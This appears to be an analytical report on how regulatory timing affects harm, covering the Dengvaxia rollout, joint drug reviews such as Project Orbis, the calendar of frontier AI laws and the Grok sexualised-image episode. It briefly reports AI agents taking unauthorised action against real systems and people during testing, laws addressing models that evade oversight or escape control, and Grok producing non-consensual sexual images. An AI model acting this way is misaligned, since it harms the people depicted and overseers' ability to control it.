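The vaccine cut hospital admissions by about four-fifths among children who had already had dengue, but raised the risk of admission among those who had not. In the age group that the Philippines vaccinated, the confidence intervals for never-infected children include no change in risk, so the trials alone don't prove harm at that age. But the pattern is the same as in the wider group, and it fits what scientists already knew about second infections. The Philippine government suspended the programme.

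### How many cases the vaccine caused

Many Filipinos blamed the vaccine for any dengue death or hospital admission among vaccinated children. Flasche and colleagues estimated how often the vaccine was likely to be the cause. They assumed that 85% of the children had already had dengue, leaving about 125,000 who had not, and applied the risks from the trials to each group. In the trials, unvaccinated children who had already had dengue were 72% more likely to go to hospital with it than unvaccinated children who had not.

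The estimate is easy to reproduce. The calculation starts with a group of children large enough to produce 1,000 hospital cases over five years if none were vaccinated.

| | Cases without vaccination | Cases with vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Already infected (85% of children) | 907 | 181 |
| Never infected (15% of children) | 93 | 134 |
| Total | 1,000 | 315 |

The vaccine prevents 726 cases in the first group and causes 41 in the second, or about 18 prevented for each one caused. Those 41 are 13% of the 315 cases that still occur. Flasche and colleagues estimate that the vaccine causes 28% of the severe cases that still occur, and prevents about ten severe cases for each one it causes. Most severe cases among vaccinated children would therefore have happened anyway, and no doctor could tell from a single case whether the vaccine caused it.

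The result depends on how many children had already had dengue. The vaccine would account for 20% of hospital cases if the true figure were 70%, and 10% if it were 90%. Flasche and colleagues also assumed that one dose carries the same risks and benefits as three, which no trial had tested, and they used only the trials' central estimates, which have wide margins of error.

Later evidence from the Philippines is limited by inconclusive test results. Dai, Sy and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk*, tested blood from 100 vaccinated children who had come to clinics with a fever. Dengue caused the fever in 10 of the 23 children who had never been infected with it before vaccination, and in 7 of the 53 who had. But the comparison leaves out 24 children with dengue whose earlier infection status the test could not determine. If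 all 24 had been infected before vaccination, the rate in the previously infected group would be 31 of 77, or 40%, almost the same as the 43% in the never-infected group.

### Should the Philippines have waited?

The figures support the argument that the countries with the most dengue had the most to gain from the early launch. On the central estimates, the programme would cut hospital cases among the vaccinated children by 69% and severe cases by 71%. The same estimates imply that vaccinating without a test reduces hospital cases overall wherever more than about a quarter of children have already had dengue, and severe cases wherever more than about 36% have. The affected regions of the Philippines were probably far above both levels.

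Waiting for richer countries would also have meant relying on regulators with little reason to hurry, since dengue does not occur regularly in most of Europe and the United States. The European Commission licensed Dengvaxia in December 2018, and the FDA followed in May 2019, more than three years after the Philippines. In the first seven months of 2019, the Philippines reported 130,463 suspected dengue cases and 561 deaths.

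The defence works less well for the children who had never had dengue. Vaccination put them at greater risk while protecting other children, and families could not know which group their child was in. Europe and the United States both limited the vaccine to people in affected areas with laboratory proof of a past infection. *Dengue Vaccine* (Paz-Bailey, Adams and colleagues, 2021) sets out the American advice for children aged 9 to 16. In Puerto Rico, home to about 90% of the people at risk in US territories, small studies suggested that around half of children that age had already had dengue. Vaccinating all of them would probably have lowered the total number of hospital cases, but American regulators refused to put the half who had never been infected at greater risk.

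The Philippines could hardly have copied this rule in 2016, because the trial results that justified it did not yet exist, but it could have started more slowly. The trials had already found an unexplained excess of hospital cases in the youngest children. The extra risk in never-infected children emerged only about two years after the first dose, and the programme reached 830,000 children in about 20 months, so it had nearly finished before anyone could detect the danger. A smaller first stage would have delayed protection for many children, but it would have exposed fewer to a risk that scientists already suspected.

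Flasche and colleagues report that the suspension also damaged trust in the dengue vaccine and made people more anxious about vaccines in general. WHO now recommends testing people before vaccination, which is costly and hard to organise. Sanofi has since stopped making Dengvaxia, citing low demand.

### Project Orbis: reviewing together, deciding apart

Cancer drug regulators have tried to shorten the wait through concurrent review, in which several authorities assess the same application at the same time and each makes its own decision. The FDA's cancer centre started one such programme, Project Orbis, in May 2019 with the Australian and Canadian regulators. The FDA's web page *Project Orbis* now lists eight partners: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The EMA is not among them.

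A full Orbis review works as follows:

1. The company asks to take part and sends the FDA a plan of where and when it will file. The drug must qualify for the FDA's priority review, a faster track for treatments that could be a significant improvement.
2. The company signs a letter for each agency that allows the regulators to share its confidential data.
3. It files in each country. The applications are similar, but each must meet local legal requirements.
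4. The agencies review the application in parallel. They work from a shared FDA template, hold joint meetings and can send the company their questions through the FDA.
5. Each agency decides alone, under its own law, and may approve the drug for different patients or refuse it.

The first review under the project ended on 17 September 2019, when the United States, Australia and Canada all approved the same drug combination for advanced cancer of the womb lining. *Meeting report*, an account of a meeting on faster cancer drug reviews, describes how Seagen, an American company, later filed its breast cancer drug Tukysa with the FDA and four partners within 30 days. The FDA approved it four months after filing, and the partners approved it within another four months.

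Not every company is ready to file everywhere at once, so the project has three types. The table is based on FDA's *Project Orbis* (2023), a guide for applicants.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company files with the partner | Within a month of filing with the FDA | More than a month after | Any time after |
| Partner receives the FDA's reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint review meetings | Yes | Yes | No |
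| Partner attends the FDA's own review meetings | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Partner and FDA review at the same time | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
| Decision close to the FDA's | Possible | No | No |

Skerritt and colleagues report that type C is the most common Orbis type. In type C, the company usually files with the partner after the FDA has approved the drug, and the partner reads the FDA's work instead of taking part in it. Much of Orbis is therefore closer to information sharing than to joint review.

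### What Orbis has changed

By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 cancer medicines through Orbis, and at least one partner had approved 88 of them. About a third of Orbis approvals were for new drugs, and most of the rest extended existing drugs to new uses. Skerritt and colleagues compare Orbis drugs with other cancer drugs at each agency.

| Agency | Reduction in filing delay behind the FDA | Change in median review time |
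|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Switzerland | 233 days | 120 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days | 94 days shorter |

Reviews got slower in Australia, Brazil and, very slightly, Israel, possibly because an agency working alongside the FDA has no finished American report to draw on and has to wait for the same answers from the company. In Australia, earlier filing saved far more time than the longer review added. In Brazil, the longer review cancelled more than half of the time saved, although this is a rough estimate because it comes from adding medians together.

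Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with Orbis, because the project accepts drugs that qualify for priority review, and companies tend to file their most valuable drugs early everywhere. Papanicolas and colleagues found a six-month difference between high-value and low-value drugs without any joint programme. Part of Australia's 395 days must reflect this selection, but selection is unlikely to explain most of the figure. The other drugs in the comparison were cancer drugs too, and cancer drugs already reach regulators outside the United States more often than other medicines do.

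A second scheme, the Access Consortium, divides the review among Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each country assesses different scientific parts of the application, the others check its report, and together they send the company a single list of questions. Every country still makes its own decision. Companies filed drugs through Access 68 to 93 days after filing with the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs. Like the Orbis figures, these compare drugs that companies chose to enter with drugs they didn't. The system is slow to set up, and during the COVID-19 pandemic its members shared information but judged full work-sharing too slow to use.

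Neither scheme fully closes the gap for patients. In many countries a public insurer must agree to pay for a drug before most people can get it, and joint reviews don't include that decision.

### Using another regulator's work

Under reliance, a regulator waits for another's assessment, gives it significant weight and then makes its own decision. This costs much less than a full review, which suits small agencies. Some delay remains, because the second regulator can't start until the first has finished. Skerritt and colleagues note that the EMA has become the main agency others rely on, partly because regulators struggle to get complete, unredacted FDA reports and English translations of Japanese ones.

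Recognition goes further, since a regulator accepts another's decision as sufficient. Few large regulators do this for medicines. The United Kingdom has a recognition procedure whose fastest route has a 60-day target, but that route excludes many of the drugs for which speed matters most, including the first drug of a new class and drugs for rare diseases. *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure* covers decisions up to May 2025, by which time 14 new active substances had gone through the slower route, 11 of them on the basis of an EMA decision. The average review took 184 days.

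Regulators have found it much easier to rely on each other's factory inspections. Before approving a drug, a regulator usually wants evidence that the plant follows good manufacturing practice, the rules on hygiene, testing and record-keeping that prevent contaminated or mislabelled batches. Without an agreement to accept each other's inspections, American and European inspectors may both visit the same plant to check the same things.

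The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its part on medicines had little practical effect for almost two decades. The two sides then spent several years auditing each other's inspection systems. In November 2017 the FDA began accepting inspections by eight member states, and in July 2019 it added the last of the 28 countries then in the EU. European inspectors now rarely need to visit an American factory with a good FDA report, and the same is true in the other direction.

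Inspection agreements work because they cover a narrow question on which the two sides already have similar standards. Whether a factory keeps its equipment clean doesn't depend on whether the patient is American or European, but whether a drug's benefits justify its risks may, because countries differ in their other treatments, their patients and, as with dengue, their exposure to the disease. Regulators who share test results on an AI model would similarly need to distinguish facts from judgements. Even for factories, recognition took about 20 months to extend from the first member states to the last, and until then the number of inspections a plant faced depended on its location.

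### Shared speed, shared mistakes

Faster joint reviews may also spread errors. Suppose each of two regulators has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking a particular danger. Both will miss it one time in 100 if they work independently, but one time in ten if the second simply follows the first. Real regulators fall between these extremes, because even those that never speak to each other read the same company's trials.

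Some evidence suggests that Orbis brings regulators' decisions closer together. *Project Orbis*, an analysis by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, found that its decisions on new drugs matched the FDA's in 88% of Orbis applications and 82% of others. Switzerland has approved fewer Orbis medicines than Australia's 64, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, regulators may agree more because they pool their expertise and spot problems sooner, or because the smaller agency defers to the larger one. Swissmedic's overall approval rate was almost the same inside Orbis (77%) as outside it (76%), which counts against the idea that joint reviews push it towards approving more drugs.

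The risk is greatest when a drug is approved early on limited evidence. Regulators often allow promising treatments for serious diseases onto the market after mid-stage trials, on condition that the company completes larger ones. If several countries approve a drug this way together and the larger trial fails, patients in all of them will have taken a drug that didn't work. When approvals are staggered, the later countries may see the result before they decide.

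Regulators who reviewed the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia later had evidence that the first ones lacked. Extra reviewers in 2015 could not have measured the risk to children who had never had dengue, because the company had not yet analysed the blood samples that revealed it. Europe and the United States wrote their restrictions after those results came out. If they had approved the vaccine jointly with the Philippines in December 2015, Puerto Rico might have started vaccinating children at the same time without testing them for past infection.

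## The calendar of frontier AI rules, 2024 to 2028

Unlike a new medicine, an AI model does not need a regulator's approval before release under the frontier AI laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea. A developer can release a model on any day, as long as it meets the duties in effect that day. Those duties start on different dates in each place.

The table gives the main dates as of early December 2026. The EU entries follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended Article 113 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The table includes the EU's high-risk rules because firms build many high-risk products on general-purpose models.

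| Rule | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Models or systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | If released before 2 August 2025, until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| EU, machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | If released before 2 August 2026, until 2 December 2026 to comply |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems (such as hiring, credit and biometrics) | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Same date | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
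| EU, high-risk systems in regulated products (such as medical devices) | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Same date | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Release reports only for new or substantially modified models |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest | Grace period on fines covers old and new models |
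| China, generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | No exemption |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 1 September 2025 | No fines | |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute | | |

### The EU's year of duties without fines

The EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that they have applied to models released on or after 2 August 2025. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore has two years to comply, while a rival that released a similar one two days later had to comply at once. This grace period matters less as developers replace their models, but more for older models that stay on sale and for those whose weights anyone can download and keep using.

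Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

For the first year, the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce these duties. It concentrated on helping firms comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk. Most of the relevant providers had also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties.

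Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission still prefers to begin with dialogue, so the first months looked much like the year before. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

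Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders to go further, using evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own way to check. This concern is fair because a power to fine does little if the regulator can't tell whether a provider's risk assessment is accurate. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use the stronger powers.

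### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. With the usual twenty-day wait, it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the duties it was meant to postpone were due to take effect.

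The Commission's case rested on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to turn general legal duties into specific tests and procedures. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, but it doesn't say how a maker of hiring software should measure either. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have complied. Without one, it has to interpret the law itself and hope that the regulator agrees.

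The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The preamble to the European Union's amendment concludes that starting the duties on time would have raised costs and put the duties themselves at risk. Bank regulators, by contrast, justified their delays by pointing to other countries.

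The Commission first proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates let firms and regulators plan, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will again face an argument over when the duties should start.

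Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for changing too little. She had argued earlier that the Act overregulates and places too many demands on high-risk systems. In her view the changes are "more cosmetic than real", and Brussels has only gained time. If she is right, firms will face the same burden sixteen months later.

This is right about most of the high-risk duties, whose content barely changed, but it understates the rest of the amendment. Legislators removed most AI in machinery from the Act's direct scope and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only make a product more convenient. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give enough protection for some duties to be dropped.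 These changes have no end date, so the amendment reduced the affected firms' obligations as well as delaying them.

Other parts of the amendment made the law stricter. One bans AI tools that make sexual deepfakes, starting on 2 December 2026. Another widens the AI Office's control over products that a company builds on models from its own corporate group.

The opposite objection is that the postponement leaves people unprotected for longer. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, that person will not have the protection that the original timetable promised. The exemption for existing systems also makes some of this loss permanent. A firm that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that design to private employers after December 2027 without meeting the new duties. Under the original timetable, it would have had to make that first sale before August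 2026 to qualify for the exemption, so the postponement gave firms sixteen more months to do so.

Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The original text of *Article 111, EU AI Act* already contained this deadline, although the law firm Cooley lists it as new.

The Commission's argument about standards is also weaker than it first appears, because the duties on general-purpose models started on time without them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Code of Practice filled part of the gap, although following it does not bring the same legal presumption as following standards. A code would have been harder to use for high-risk systems. At most a few dozen companies build the leading models, so a single office can talk to each of them, whereas a very large number of firms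 make high-risk systems and 27 countries supervise them. A short delay was defensible, but the Commission could have tried interim guidance for the most harmful uses.

### California, New York and the federal challenge

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting operations used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

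Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert help with weapons, commits a serious crime without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the final version follows SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

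New York therefore made its law somewhat less strict to match the earlier one, which makes it easier for a developer to comply with both. Some differences remain, including an office that New York created in its financial regulator, which can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order aimed to avoid "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The United States has no federal statute comparable to SB 53, although in June 2026 the government sought early access to unreleased models.

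An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. New York signed both versions of its law after the order, and National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), published in July, still describes California's duties as binding. The order still makes the calendar less certain, because a developer may put off hiring compliance staff for January 2027 if it expects a court to block the law first. A successful challenge to SB 53 would also create a gap with Europe, much as the annulment of Privacy Shield did for personal data, and the new gap would have no scheduled end.

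### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's legislature approved the AI Basic Act, also called the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act covers "high-impact" uses, the safety of high-performance models and the labelling of generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both high-impact and high-performance and face both sets of duties.

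The government promised a grace period of at least one year, but reports disagree about what it covers. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, says that it applies to investigations as well as fines. The legal publisher Chambers adds that both can still take place in exceptional circumstances. The news site AlgeriaTech says that only fines are delayed and that the ministry can still inspect firms, order corrections and suspend a dangerous service. These accounts are compatible if the ministry has kept its legal powers but promised to use them only in serious cases.

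The end of Korea's grace period may change little for the largest developers. The maximum fine, according to Park (2026), is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million, and California could seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Korean fine is so small that even if it were certain, it would hardly affect the result of the break-even test from the first section. An order to suspend the service would cost a developer far more, so Korea's influence depends on whether the ministry is willing to issue one.

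### China, Japan, the UK and the middle powers

China regulated first, with its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, which is the closest thing to a standstill in the table. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops without offering them there. Much of their purpose is to control content, so their early date doesn't mean that China was two years ahead of the EU on catastrophic risk.

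Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no fines. The UK has no AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers, and regulators apply existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer safety.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. For each, it records provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning certain practices and reporting serious incidents.

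Sixteen of the twenty places in the study had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were legally binding. Eleven had at least one provision in every area, and only five had more than one in each. No place outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Bans covered what people do with a system about four times as often as what the system can do, so the authorities can often act only after someone has misused it.

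The 22% figure weights each provision equally, so a country with one strong law and ten strategy papers looks weaker than a country with only one law. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many documents a government has published. Most of these jurisdictions have never promised a European-style rule, so they are not late in adopting one. A few may adopt one later. Schwab and colleagues mention that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the study's most demanding duties for providers, and that Brazil and Chile are also legislating.

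### The windows in months

The dates in the first table give several windows. The months below are rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Duty | Earlier start | Later start | Window | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California, 1 January 2026 | New York, 1 January 2027 | 12 months | Timing |
| Assess and manage severe risks from the most advanced models | EU, 2 August 2025 | California, 1 January 2026 | 5 months | Mostly timing, with lasting differences in scope |
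| Face fines for breaking those duties | California, 1 January 2026 | EU, 2 August 2026 | 7 months | Timing |
| Meet special duties for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring | South Korea, 22 January 2026 | EU, 2 December 2027 | 22 months | Timing, with a lasting difference in fines |
| Evaluate an advanced model because the law requires it | EU, 2 August 2025 | UK, no date | No end | Lasting |

The EU's duties began five months before California's, but California could penalise developers seven months before the EU could. A developer that broke both laws in spring 2026 therefore risked a fine only in California. A calendar that lists only application dates would miss this difference and show Europe ahead throughout.

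South Korea's rules on sensitive uses of AI were due to take effect six months before the EU's, but the EU's postponement lengthened the gap to 22 months. A firm could launch such a system in the EU first to avoid the special duties. It would gain little from avoiding Korea's fines, which are small, but an early European launch would qualify its product for the EU's exemption for existing designs.

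Some differences between the EU's and California's rules will remain even though both laws can now be enforced. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore faces the EU's strictest duties and none under SB 53, unless its developer later adds enough computing to pass California's threshold. The EU can also order a provider to withdraw a model, while SB 53 relies mainly on publication, incident reports and penalties.

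How much people in the later jurisdiction lose out during a window depends on what the early rule requires of developers. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. One is that AI firms can easily comply in one market only, because they can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documents. The GDPR, by contrast, led firms to rebuild their data systems. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much.

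Some EU duties can protect people outside the EU, while others do not. If a developer trained a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, Californians benefited from that during the five months before SB 53 took effect. A risk report that went only to the EU's AI Office did not protect them.

### Models that never reach the market

Many of these duties start with a release, so the calendar gives only the earliest date they can begin. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, advises companies to check their compliance before they enter the Korean market. China's measures apply once a company offers a service to the public. Most of the EU's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but a provider must tell the Commission when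 it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

California's rules reach further. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety report by the time it deploys a new model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation, so a company's own use doesn't trigger a report. But a large developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents even if they happen inside the company. The state keeps the summaries confidential.

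Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments, and releases it in July. Outsiders would see the Californian safety report in July. California's officials would receive about two summaries before then, and the AI Office would know that the model existed.

AI models can cause trouble for outsiders before they are released. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts in July 2026 of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The testers were deliberately trying to find out what the agents could do, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in everyday use inside a company.

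A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up sales, which will usually matter more to it than avoiding a few months of paperwork. That could change if the model is most valuable for building the next one. A common start date for all the laws in the table would not close this gap, because the developer decides when to release the model.

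## Grok's image generator and laws not yet in force, 2025–26

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let its chatbot Grok edit photographs on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Some laws against such images were then in force, some had passed but did not yet apply, and others did not exist. The episode can therefore help show how much of the harm came from the timing of the laws.

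### How many images Grok made

Image requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

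The newspaper ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images from 1–7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, a European research group, collected its own 20,000 images in the last week of December for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, analysed 24 hours of the account's output, according to TechSpot.

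| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, of whom 81% were women |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour |

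CCDH's total is higher than the newspaper's partly because it includes men and children. It also counts images of people in swimwear, and nobody could check whether the people shown had consented, so the three million total is not a count of illegal images.

The number of images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's definition was broader than the legal one, so some of the images may not qualify.

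Grok was still making sexualised images of real people after X had tightened its controls. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled public conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing such images made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured, the share is 2.94%.

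The drop from January is smaller than comparing 65% with 3% suggests, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images of real people. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, and X may have removed some of those images for being abusive. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

### Which laws authorities could use in early January

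Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest platforms, including X, identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

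| Rule | Applies from | Usable in the first week of January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| UK offences of sharing intimate images without consent and of making indecent images of children | Already in force | Yes |
| UK offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 | No |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | 17 March 2025 | Yes, against X |
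| EU Digital Services Act | 2023 for the largest platforms | Yes, against X |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No fines until August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on tools that make such images | 2 December 2026 | No, it did not exist |
| US Take It Down Act, crime of publishing | 19 May 2025 | Yes, mainly for nudity and sexual acts |
| US Take It Down Act, platforms' removal duty | 19 May 2026 | No |
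| Blocking powers in Indonesia and Malaysia | Already in force | Yes |

Legislators had passed the British offence of creating images and the American removal duty in 2025, but neither was yet in force. The EU had not yet passed its ban, and the DSA did not cover Grok's own app and website. In an update on 3 February, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom could require age checks if the service published pornography, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images.

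### What X changed and how governments responded

| Date | X and xAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 3 January | Musk warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as those who upload it | |
| 5 January | | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | X limits the Grok account's image tool to paying users | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026 |
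| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal case. Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok by this date |
| 14 January | | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | X says the Grok account will no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing | A British minister signs the order that starts the new offence |
| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal case under the DSA |
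| 3 February | | Britain's data protection regulator opens an inquiry |
| 6 February | | The British offence takes effect |

AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the paywall and almost all of those made after it. If those users kept requesting images at the same rate, the paywall cut the number of images by almost four-fifths. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the paywall amounted to "monetising abuse".

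The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, just before X announced its second round of restrictions. Both rounds applied to users everywhere. X also promised to block such images of real people entirely in countries where they were illegal, which made a person's protection depend partly on local law. Indonesia and Malaysia, which had no AI statute, used general powers over internet services to cut off access to Grok, then restored it within weeks.

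X and xAI said little about the cause. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the Grok account that admitted "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's output is not a company statement. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither company answered questions from the New York Times.

Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X did not change Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics calls this regulatory arbitrage, because the riskier tool stayed available where the DSA did not apply. But xAI had offered explicit images on its own site since August 2025, so it did not have to move anything. This difference between the rules also had no end date.

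### Britain's unsigned order

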